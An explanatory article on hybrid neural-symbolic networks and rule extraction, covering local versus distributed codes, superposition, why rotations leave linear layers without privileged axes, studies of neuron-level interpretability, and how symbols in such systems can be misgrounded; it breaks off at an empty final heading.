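# Hybrid neural networks, distributed representations and the extraction of readable rules

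## Hybrid networks, local and distributed representations, and rules

A hybrid neural network is a computer model that joins trained layers of numerical weights to a part made of symbols or logical rules. The weights come out of a training procedure that adjusts them to fit examples. The rules come from people, or from a program that searches for them, and a person can read them one at a time. Rule extraction works in the other direction: it starts from a finished network, the source network, and produces if-then rules that describe, more or less closely, what the network computes. Both kinds of work go back to the late 1980s, and there is now a lot of it. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, classified 132 methods for getting symbolic knowledge out of trained models and 117 for putting it in. (The name "hybrid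 neural network" also belongs to an unrelated field that wires living neurons to artificial ones.)

The main reason to extract rules from a trained network is to explain its decisions. The network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading it why one loan applicant was approved and the next rejected. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, argues that networks cannot be accepted in air traffic control, power plants and surgery until people can access their internal states and interpret them unambiguously.

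### A small network with numbers

A network consists of units, each holding one number, its activation. Connections carry activations between units, and each connection has a weight that multiplies the activation it carries. To get its activation, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the sum. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a large class of networks in nearly these terms ("connectionism" is the older name for modelling thought with networks). A linear layer computes the sums for a whole row of units at once.

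Take a toy network that scores loan applications. Input x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 otherwise; x₂ is 1 if the applicant offers collateral. Between the inputs and the output y sit two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5)
- y = 0.5h₁ + h₂

The activation function is max(0, ·), which replaces negative sums with zero. An applicant with an income and no collateral gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and a score of 0.5. Without the max, the two layers would multiply out into a single one, y = 2.5x₂, and income would not affect the score.

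Suppose the right score for this applicant was 1. The squared error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how steeply the error changes with each weight and constant, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For the output's weight on h₁, the slope is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −1, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6. The same calculation, carried back through the layers, moves the output's constant from 0 to 0.1, the weight from x₁ to h₁ from 2 to 2.05, and h₁'s constant from −1 to −0.95. The score is now 0.76 and the error about 0.06. The other weights don't change, because x₂ and h₂ were both zero for this applicant. Training repeats this process many times over many examples.

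The procedure does not fix what h₁ or h₂ should stand for. People assign meanings to the inputs and outputs, but the hidden units get whatever weights reduce the error. The issue does not arise in a network without hidden units. As Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, such a network has no internal representation and can use only the coding supplied by its inputs.

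Gradient descent also requires the model's output to change smoothly as the weights change or, as Ciatto and colleagues put it, the function must be differentiable with respect to its parameters. An ordinary if-then rule does not meet this requirement. Its conclusion switches from false to true at one point and is constant everywhere else, so the slope there is zero and gives no direction in which to adjust the weights. Anyone who builds a hybrid network has to work around this problem.

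### Ways of joining weights to rules

One way is to turn the rules into a network and then train it. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, illustrate this with three rules: A holds if B and C do; B holds if C and E do and D does not; D holds if E does. Each letter becomes a unit. Unit B can be given weights of 4 from C, 4 from E and −4 from D, plus a constant of −6. The sum is then 2 when C and E are on and D is off, and −2 or lower in every other case. A smooth S-shaped activation function turns 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12, so the unit follows the rule closely. Because the function has a slope everywhere, gradient descent can adjust the unit's weights. The purpose of training is to improve the rules, since hand-written rules are often wrong or incomplete. Even these three rules are flawed, because B requires E without D, but D holds whenever E does,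 so the rules can never produce B. The best-known early system of this kind is KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network).

The meaning of the weights is less certain after training. If every unit is still close to fully on or fully off, one can read each as a true-or-false rule. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that almost every extraction method of its time assumes that units behave this way and that training has not much changed what they mean.

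A different design keeps the two parts separate and runs them in sequence. Trained layers convert perceptual input into symbols, and a conventional program reasons with those symbols. For example, to add two handwritten numbers, a network could turn each image into a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and an ordinary addition routine could then compute the sum. The addition can be fully inspected, but the step from pixels to digits is as opaque as in any other network.

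In the third common design, logic-like layers sit among the linear ones, and the builder replaces the logical operations with smooth arithmetic. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues describe a system, Neural Logic Programming, that computes the confidence of an "and" as a product and that of an "or" as a sum. If one condition holds with confidence 0.9 and another with 0.8, their conjunction gets 0.72, and a small rise in the first confidence raises the result by 0.8 times as much. Gradients can therefore pass through the logic and be used to train the linear layers on either side of it. This kind of "and" is as readable as logic can be if its two inputs stand for something, but they may well come from a linear layer, whose outputs may not.

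Smolensky anticipated this difficulty. He granted that a model combining two formalisms might have considerable practical value, but asked how the two would communicate and how such a system would change with experience. He preferred to build the rule-follower out of network units too. Most later designs did not do this, and the question of what passes between the two parts remained open.

### Four animals, two codes

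How much a reader can learn from a single unit depends on the code the network uses. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, set out the two possibilities. In a local representation one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. Here are four animals in both codes, with four units each time:

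| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Gibbon | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Trout | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, unit 1 is the chimpanzee unit and there is nothing more to know about it. In the distributed code no single unit identifies an animal. Units 1 and 2 are on for all the apes, while unit 3 is on for chimpanzees and trout, a pair for which English has no word. (Networks can go further and store more concepts than they have units, as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.)

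The argument for distributed codes that Hinton and colleagues develop most fully is that they help a network generalise. Their example is a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it likelier that gorillas do. An output unit for "likes onions" can be added to the table, with all its weights at zero, and trained to give 1 for chimpanzees. In the distributed code three units are active, so each of their weights rises by a third. Gorillas and gibbons share two of those units, so they now score two thirds without any training of their own. In the local code only the chimpanzee unit's weight changes, and the gorilla score stays at zero. If the network with the distributed code later learns that gibbons dislike onions, the weights from units 1 and 2 fall, and the gorilla score falls with them. The remaining association with onions shifts toward unit 3, which distinguishes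 chimpanzees from other apes.

The trout has also gained a third of a point, because it shares unit 3. Hinton and colleagues call it interference when things that ought to be unrelated affect each other like this. The same mechanism produces generalisation, and whether the sharing helps depends on whether similar patterns belong to things that really are similar. Smolensky makes the point more generally, that the similarities among the chosen patterns largely determine how a model generalises.

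A second attraction of distributed representations was their tolerance of damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to go from the spelling of 20 three-letter words to their meanings. Each meaning was a random selection from 30 semantic features. The network had 20 intermediate units between spelling and meaning, and each word used many of them. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable, whereas it would have wiped out one word completely if each word had its own unit. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of some other word.

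They also damaged the network by adding noise to every connection of the intermediate units, which cut its performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining restored performance much faster than the original training had built it. Words left out of the retraining also improved, even though their meanings were random and unrelated to those of the retrained words. A network with a separate unit for each word could not produce this effect, which depends on every weight helping to store every word. The test used only twenty random words, so the numbers may not carry over to large networks, but the mechanism is clear enough. The network is also hard to read, because if removing a unit makes performance on several words slightly worse, that unit does not represent any one of them.

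Local and distributed codes are also less distinct in practice than in the table. Hinton and colleagues concede that a local code behaves much like a distributed one when activity spreads from each unit to the units for related concepts. The local code still has one unit per concept, which makes it easier for the network's builder to know what the parts stand for. But they warn that labelled units can give an illusion of understanding if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, a concern that applies to every attempt to make networks readable.

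Smolensky reports that rule-based systems seemed too brittle at the time to model human expertise, and that writing down an expert's knowledge as rules looked impractical in many areas, including common sense. He also gives an example of why a distributed code is hard to translate into rules. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for "coffee" that includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee instead leaves a different pattern. The results form a family of similar patterns, so the word "coffee" in a rule has no single pattern to refer to.

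Smolensky hypothesized from cases like this that complete and precise descriptions of such a system are generally workable only at the level of units, and that descriptions in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. If he is right, rules extracted from a distributed network will mostly be approximations, and we need to ask how closely they match the network and how we can tell.

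### Rules, trees and where they come from

A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this output follows". The conditions can be yes-or-no facts or numerical thresholds. In a case study by Diederich, seven rules were extracted from a support vector machine, another kind of trained classifier, which recognised the author of business news articles from the words in them. One rule assigns an article to the author in question if its value for the word "market" is at most 0.075 and its value for "number" is above 0.1. Anyone can check whether an article meets these conditions, but it is not at all obvious why they should pick out this author.

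Rules of this kind join their conditions with "and", which makes them conjunctions. An M-of-N rule is more compact: it fires when at least M of its N listed conditions are true. Let a mean that a loan applicant has a steady income, b that the applicant has debts, and c that the applicant owns a home. The rule "approve if 2-of-{a, not b, c}" then stands for three conjunctions, any one of which is enough:

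- if a and not b, approve
- if a and c, approve
- if not b and c, approve

The saving grows quickly, and a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 conjunctions with one line. M-of-N rules also suit networks because a weighted sum can be used to count true conditions. For example, a unit that computes a − b + c − 0.5 gets a positive sum exactly when at least two of the three loan conditions are true.

A decision tree arranges conditions as a series of questions, where each answer determines either the next question or the output. For the loan rule, the first question could be about income and the second about debts. An applicant with an income and no debts is approved, and one with debts and no income is refused. In the other two cases, the decision depends on the home. Each path from the first question to an output is a conjunction, so a tree is a set of rules in which exactly one applies to any given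 case. People find small trees easy to follow, but both trees and rule lists become harder to follow as they grow. Diederich remarks that a badly organised rule base could not be called transparent if each rule had hundreds of conditions.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the methods that produce such rules from networks, and the field still uses their scheme. Part of it sorts methods by how much of the network they examine. Extraction from the weights, called "decompositional", takes the hidden and output units one at a time, derives a rule for when each unit turns on from its weights and constant, and combines these rules into a set for the whole network. Extraction from the answers, called "pedagogical", treats the network as a closed box and looks for rules that connect its inputs directly to its outputs. "Eclectic"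 methods mix the two, for example by using the weights to identify which inputs matter and the answers to write the rules. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended the scheme to other types of network, including recurrent ones, in which activity loops back.

The loan unit shows the difference. Someone working from the weights sees 1, −1, 1 and −0.5, notices that the three conditions count equally and that any two push the sum above zero, and writes down the 2-of-3 rule. Someone working from the answers tests all eight combinations of a, b and c, gets four approvals, and finds that the same rule fits them. Both approaches get harder as the number of inputs grows. According to Diederich, the basic search through a unit's weights grows exponentially with the number of its inputs, so practical methods use heuristics to limit it. A network with 30 yes-or-no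 inputs has over a billion possible combinations, so a method that relies on answers usually has to choose which ones to test. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) uses the network's answers to chosen inputs to grow a decision tree that approximates the network.

Extracted rules can be evaluated by their fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the source network give the same output, and a high figure holds only for the kind of inputs tested. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model or a rule set gives the correct output. If the loan network wrongly turns down every applicant under 25 and the extracted rules do the same, those cases raise the rules' fidelity but lower their accuracy.

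## Why a trainable linear layer spreads concepts across many units

Many different sets of weights can give a network exactly the same error. For two linear layers in a row, a little algebra is enough to describe this freedom. Write W₁ for the first layer's table of weights (its matrix), with one row for each hidden unit, and W₂ for the second layer's. The argument that concepts will end up spread over the hidden units then goes like this:

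1. If nothing sits between the two layers, the output depends only on what they do together, which is the matrix product W₂W₁. The training error depends on the output, so it too depends only on the product.
2. Take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹. The product becomes W₂R⁻¹RW₁, the two in the middle cancel, and the network computes the same function as before.
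3. A version of the layer in which each unit matches one concept therefore has the same error as endless versions in which every unit is a mixture. Nothing in the error favours the readable version.

Any readable units in a trained linear layer arise either by chance or from something other than the training error.

### The argument in numbers

Let a be a loan applicant's monthly income and b the monthly outgoings, both in thousands, and let the network output what is left over, a − b. In the readable version the hidden units are h = (a, b) and the output weights are (1, −1). Now mix the units with R = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]], which is a rotation through about 53 degrees:

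- unit 1 = 0.6a + 0.8b
- unit 2 = −0.8a + 0.6b

Multiplying the output weights by R⁻¹ turns them into (−0.2, −1.4). The new output is −0.2(0.6a + 0.8b) − 1.4(−0.8a + 0.6b). The coefficients of a add up to −0.12 + 1.12 = 1 and those of b to −0.16 − 0.84 = −1, so the output is still a − b. For an applicant with an income of 3 and outgoings of 2, the activations change from 3 and 2 to 3.4 and −1.2, but the output is still −0.68 + 1.68 = 1.

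Unit 1 cannot be interpreted on its own. It has the value 3 both for an applicant who earns 5 and spends nothing and for one who earns 1 and spends 3, but the network gives the first a score of 5 and the second a score of −2.

With two hidden units, R has four free numbers. Each unit stays matched to one concept only if every row and column of R has exactly one non-zero entry, which leaves just two free numbers, the scales of the units. With 256 units, R has 65,536 free numbers, but only 256 if each unit is to stay matched to one concept. A randomly chosen R therefore has practically no chance of keeping the units readable.

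*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent words. Multiplying the embedding by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes its units completely different. The paper says that such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing about the network's design makes the directions of the individual units (the axes) special. It still makes sense to look for meaningful directions in the layer, such as the difference between "man" and "woman", but there is no reason to expect any of them to coincide with a unit.

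### Separately trained networks

If the training error does not determine how concepts are mixed across units, two networks that learn the same task from different random weights should hold much the same information in different mixtures. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports this for transformers, the design behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running sum of activations called the residual stream. McCann found that independently trained transformers computed the same function, but their residual streams differed by what looked like a uniformly random rotation. A rotation fitted on a single batch of activations let tools made for reading or steering one model work on the other without retraining.

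Different models can use each other's activations. A language model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a second model's activations at the word "France", rotated and rescaled them, and put them in place of the first model's activations at "Germany". The answer changed to "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they inserted the model's own activations for "France". More flexible ways of converting the activations rarely did better than a rotation with one overall scale. So there is no reason to expect a rule about unit 17 in one model to hold for unit 17 in another, even if both models can name the same capitals.

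### Penalties and optimizers

The most common penalty on large weights doesn't favor the readable version over its rotations. This penalty, which builders often add to the error, is the sum of the squared weights. In the income example it comes to 4 for both versions. The readable one has 1 + 1 in each layer, and the mixed one has 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 2 in the first layer and 0.04 + 1.96 = 2 in the second. Every rotation gives the same total, because rotations preserve sums of squares. Other choices of R can change it. For example, doubling the weight into the income unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged but raises that unit's share of the penalty from 2 to 4.25. The penalty therefore does affect how the network scales its units.

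A penalty on absolute values does break the tie. The readable version costs 4 and the mixed one 2.8 + 1.6 = 4.4, so of these two the readable one is cheaper. This is because the penalty favours weights of exactly zero, and the readable version has two of them in its first layer. But the cheapest arrangement of zeros need not match the concepts. Suppose the network has to output both a − b and a + b. With the units scaled as cheaply as possible, separate units for a and b cost 2.83 in each layer, 5.66 in all. Units for a − b and a + b cost exactly the same, so the penalty gives no reason to keep income and outgoings apart. In the original task it even favours a mixture, because one unit carrying 0.71(a − b), with an output weight of 1.41, could do the whole job for 2.83. Income would then not appear anywhere in the layer as a separate quantity. (Sparse and logic-based layers impose zeros or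 fixed forms by design, at some cost in training.)

The training procedure can also make the choice of axes matter. Suppose someone rotates a network's starting weights, trains it and then reverses the rotation. Plain gradient descent ends with the same model as it would have without the rotation, as the LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, does not. Adam's path depends on the choice of axes, even where the error does not, because Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of how large that weight's slopes have been. If the slopes for two weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the step size is 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights by 0.06 and 0.08. Adam's first step moves both by 0.1, which is a different direction. If the axes are rotated so that the whole slope falls on one weight,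 Adam's first step goes in the same direction as plain gradient descent's.

This effect seems to be visible in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some axes of the residual stream are special although nothing in the mathematics of the architecture makes them so. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, and were more confident in ruling out two other candidates, the layers that normalize activations and the rounding of numbers. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) argues that any theory of why Adam works so well has to take this dependence on axes into account.

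This is in some tension with McCann's uniformly random rotations, because if Adam strongly aligned activations with the axes, separate models should look more like copies of each other with the axes reordered. Both can be true if Adam affects only a few axes, or affects them weakly. Either way, unusually large activations on an axis don't show that the axis has a meaning, since the optimizer's effect on it is unrelated to concepts.

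### What an activation function changes

So far we have assumed that nothing sits between the two layers. If we add ReLU, the function max(0, ·), after the first layer, the readable version still outputs 3 − 2 = 1 for an applicant with an income of 3 and outgoings of 2, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. In the mixed version, the activations of 3.4 and −1.2 become 3.4 and 0, and the output is −0.68. R⁻¹ can no longer undo R because ReLU has replaced the −1.2 with 0.

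A few changes still leave the output as it was. Units can swap places if their weights move with them. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the output, because max(0, 2z) = 2 × max(0, z). With tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, a unit can change sign if its outgoing weights do the same. None of these changes mixes one unit with another, so the individual units now matter. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) gives the general condition for a quantity to be independent of the axes, which is that it stays essentially the same when everything is measured in a different set of axes. A function applied to each unit separately does not meet this condition.

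In *The Weights Already Know*, Henry (2026) trained 1,569 networks with ReLU units. When two networks learned the same task from different random starts, their activation directions overlapped no more than chance, but after a fitted rotation the overlap in early layers was 0.99. Reordering units is itself a rotation (or a rotation plus a reflection), so the second network's units could be mixtures of the first's, or merely similar units in a different order.

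The restriction also holds only if the units' inputs reach the bend in the function. Elhage and colleagues gave the ReLU units of a small network adjustable constants, and training made all the constants positive. This kept the units above zero, where ReLU returns its input unchanged, so the layer was effectively linear again and could mix concepts across units.

A more direct test is to change the activation function and see whether the activations change with it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes new activation functions that single out directions other than those of the units. After training, activations clustered around the new directions instead of the individual units. So the units of an ordinary network are special only because its activation function is applied to each one separately. Normalizers, optimizers and starting weights can also single out directions, and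 *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) aims to separate their effects from those of the activation function.

### Why concepts still share units

Fixed axes do not guarantee one concept per unit. Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a unit has a meaning, and their experiments show how concepts can still share units.

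Their main model compresses n concepts into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs them. Each concept is 0 (absent) in a chosen share of the inputs and has a random value between 0 and 1 in the rest. The hidden layer computes h = Wx, and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a list of constants.

A network with one hidden unit for two concepts can use the unit for the first concept and always output the average for the second. It can also store both, as h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct them as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If only the first concept is present, with a value of 1, h is 1 and the reconstruction is correctly (1, 0). If only the second is present, with the same value, h is −1 and the reconstruction is correctly (0, 1). The method fails when both are present. For example, two values of 1 cancel, so h is 0 and the reconstruction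 is (0, 0).

Whether two concepts should share a unit depends on how often both are present at once. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p²/3 when they share the unit and p/3 − p²/4 when one has it to itself. At p = 0.1 the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031, so sharing reduces the error roughly ninefold. If both concepts are always present, the errors are about 0.33 and 0.083, so sharing makes the error four times larger. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, and sharing gives the lower error below that value.

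Without the final ReLU, storing two concepts in one unit never helps. An input of (1, 0) comes back as (1, −1), because nothing removes the false signal on the second concept. Elhage and colleagues saw the same difference with 20 concepts of decreasing importance and five hidden units. A linear network always kept the five most important concepts and dropped the rest. The network with an output ReLU did this only when the concepts were common. As they became rarer, it stored more of them, first in opposite pairs like x₁ − x₂ and later in more complicated arrangements.

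Large networks have far more room for this kind of storage. Suppose each concept is a random pattern of plus and minus ones over 1,000 units. Two such patterns typically overlap by about 3%, so reading out one concept while another is active gives an error of about that size. With ten other active concepts the error is around 10%, and with a thousand it is about as large as the signal. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has units, as long as few of them are active at once.

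*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a similar model in which all concepts are equally important, and classifies the outcomes by r, the number of concepts the network effectively represents. If r is at most m, the directions need not overlap. If r is between m and n, the directions have to overlap and the network still drops some concepts, which the paper calls partial representation. In full representation, r equals n and the network represents every concept.

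In all these models the hidden layer is linear, so one can rotate it freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, using ten concepts and five units. They trained 1,000 networks for each level of rarity and kept the best. When concepts were common, each unit tended to represent one concept. As concepts became rarer, more units represented several, and some networks had both kinds of unit. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this generalizes to real networks.

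Concepts can also share units even when a network has enough units to represent them separately. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network with four ReLU units that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network can conveniently use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and approximate each square with straight line segments. Each unit then responds to x + y or x − y, and none represents x or y alone. The calculation depends on these mixtures, so more training would not separate the two inputs. A network may also use a single unit for two concepts that nearly always occur together in its training data.

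Random starting weights add to the mixing because they make every hidden unit respond a little to every input. Gradient descent then separates two concepts only to the extent that mixing them causes errors. According to the same post, these errors are rare when the concepts are rare. Two independent concepts that each occur in 1% of inputs occur together in one input in 10,000, and random variation in training can easily outweigh this weak signal. Training may then stop at a solution with low error whose units are still mixed, even though a solution with less mixing exists.

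### Four properties that come apart

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. People often use the word interchangeably with superposition, and both get confused with distributed representation and with plain redundancy, where several units carry the same information. Each of the four can occur without the other three:

| What occurs alone | Example | Why the others are absent |
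|---|---|---|
| Distributed representation | For a rectangle, unit 1 is width + height and unit 2 is width − height | Two concepts have two units; each unit has one sensible meaning (size, elongation); the network needs both |
| Superposition | A driving network's only unit is positive for a left bend ahead and negative for a right bend | Each concept uses one unit; the concepts are closely related; there is no spare copy |
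| Polysemanticity | One unit turns on for unsigned forms and for forms in a foreign currency, because a clerk has to check both; a second unit is idle | Each concept uses one unit; there are as many units as concepts; there is no spare copy |
| Redundancy | Two units both carry the applicant's income | There is one concept, and each unit stands for it alone |

One could object that "direction of the next bend" in the driving example is really one concept with a sign. The objection is fair, and it applies to superposition generally, because we can't tell whether there are more concepts than units until we decide what counts as a concept. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and aren't confident in any of them.

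Rotated, superposed and redundant codes need different remedies. The rotated rectangle code needs only a change of axes, after which one unit represents the width and the other the height. No change of axes can give every concept its own unit if there are more concepts than units, as in a superposed code. Methods that assume a small number of underlying factors can therefore work well on a rotated code and do nothing for a superposed one. In a redundant code, one can ignore the spare units. The network that Hinton and colleagues trained on word meanings combined a distributed code with some redundancy, which is why it could survive the loss of a unit.

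### Rotating a trained network

The best-known test of whether individual units are special is to rotate a trained layer and count how many readable units are left. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied this test to the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise kinds of places. Each of the layer's 256 units scans the image for its own pattern. Earlier research had found individual units no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. If that were generally true, a random rotation should change which concepts the units match but leave the number of concepts matched about the same.

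The researchers assembled images in which people had labelled the areas showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, so that they would not have to rely on their own impressions. For each unit, they marked the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the labels for 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two areas combined. This is a low threshold, though they report that other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks. As a check, they asked people to judge the labels for units that earlier raters had found interpretable. In the fifth layer, these judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels written by people.

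The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80% after the rotation. Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew with the angle. The network classified images just as well as before, because the next layer could undo the rotation exactly, as R⁻¹ does in the income example. Bau and colleagues conclude that good performance neither guarantees readable units nor requires them. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and the other on objects.

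The experiment shows that training put recognisable concepts on the units of this layer more often than on arbitrary directions, but it doesn't identify the cause. The obvious candidate is ReLU, which AlexNet applies to the units of that layer, but Bau and colleagues did not vary the activation function.

A more recent comparison comes close to isolating the difference between a layer with an activation function and one without. Transformers contain blocks called MLPs, in which hidden units with an activation function feed a linear layer, whose outputs go into the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how many units it takes to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. After "The parents", for example, the model should choose "are" over "is". The researchers ranked the units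 by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the linear layer's outputs. With a better ranking method, about 200 hidden units reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Two models from another family, Gemma 2, gave similar results. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the hidden units do better because the activation function makes their axes special. The hidden layer in Llama is also several times wider than the output, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the linear layer computes its outputs from these hidden units, so it receives information held in relatively few units and spreads it across far more.

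### How mixed are the units behind an activation function?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), repeats the usual account that superposition makes even these hidden units polysemantic. Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata had helped to find the original example, an image network that seemed to spread its "car" concept over unrelated dog units, but now thinks it was a misreading, because no later unit reads that combination. Ordinary improvements to the same network's design, with no change in its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted units in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of unit "poles" (a unit's positive or negative side) have one main job.

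Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by growth. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is typical, the concepts combined in units that look polysemantic are not arbitrary, because each unit's history explains them. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, though, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

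*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of its many groups of units, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of units, and a second model used these to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a unit would fire on a given passage or a random one. Some units remained polysemantic.

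The number of units that matter may be a better measure of readability than their share. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their units but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of units needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A rule that mentioned all of these units would be useless to a human reader, even if each unit were clear.

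Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units contribute to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in a Llama model adds "John" both in questions about a program that cracks passwords (John the Ripper) and in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. The unit looks polysemantic if one considers only its inputs. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, and that those units mostly represent concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can have a distributed representation even where the individual units are readable, and that a rule for recalling it would have to combine many of them.

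## When the symbols in a hybrid network mean something other than their labels

The builder of a hybrid network can do something about mixed units at the point where the trained layers meet the rules. The rules mention a fixed list of symbols, so the builder gives each symbol a unit of its own and names the unit after it. But the name plays no part in training. If the training data contain only final answers, gradient descent adjusts the units until the rules produce those answers, and the intended meanings may not be the only ones that work. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats this as an identifiability issue, meaning that the data also fit readings of the symbols that the designer did not foresee. ("Neurosymbolic" is the usual name for hybrids of this kind.)

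### Two images and an exclusive-or

Suppose that two images each show a handwritten 0 or 1. One classifier, used on both images, names the digits, and a fixed rule outputs 1 if the names differ and 0 if they match. Logicians call this operation exclusive-or. The training data contain every combination of digits with the correct exclusive-or, but nobody has labelled the individual images. The classifier can name the digits in four ways:

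| Name for images of 0 | Name for images of 1 | Output for two 0s | Output for a 0 and a 1 | Output for two 1s | Fits every label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The second mapping swaps 0 and 1, so the network mislabels every image. The rule is still readable, and every answer is right because exclusive-or depends only on whether the digits differ, which swapping both doesn't change.

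More data would not help, since the training set already covers every combination. Gradient descent also does not favor the right mapping. The network outputs 1 with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p and q are the classifier's probabilities that the first and second images show a 1. Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q only exchanges the two terms. In a classifier that ends in an S-shaped function, reversing the signs of the last weights and constant makes exactly this replacement. So if the random starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, training is as likely to end in the swapped mapping as in the right one.

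In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) contrast this exclusive-or task with addition. If the label is the sum of the two digits, swapping 0 and 1 turns 0 + 0 into 2, so only the right mapping fits. The swapped network is harmless if people use it only for exclusive-or, but an addition program that reuses its classifier will compute 1 + 1 as 0.

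### Counting reasoning shortcuts

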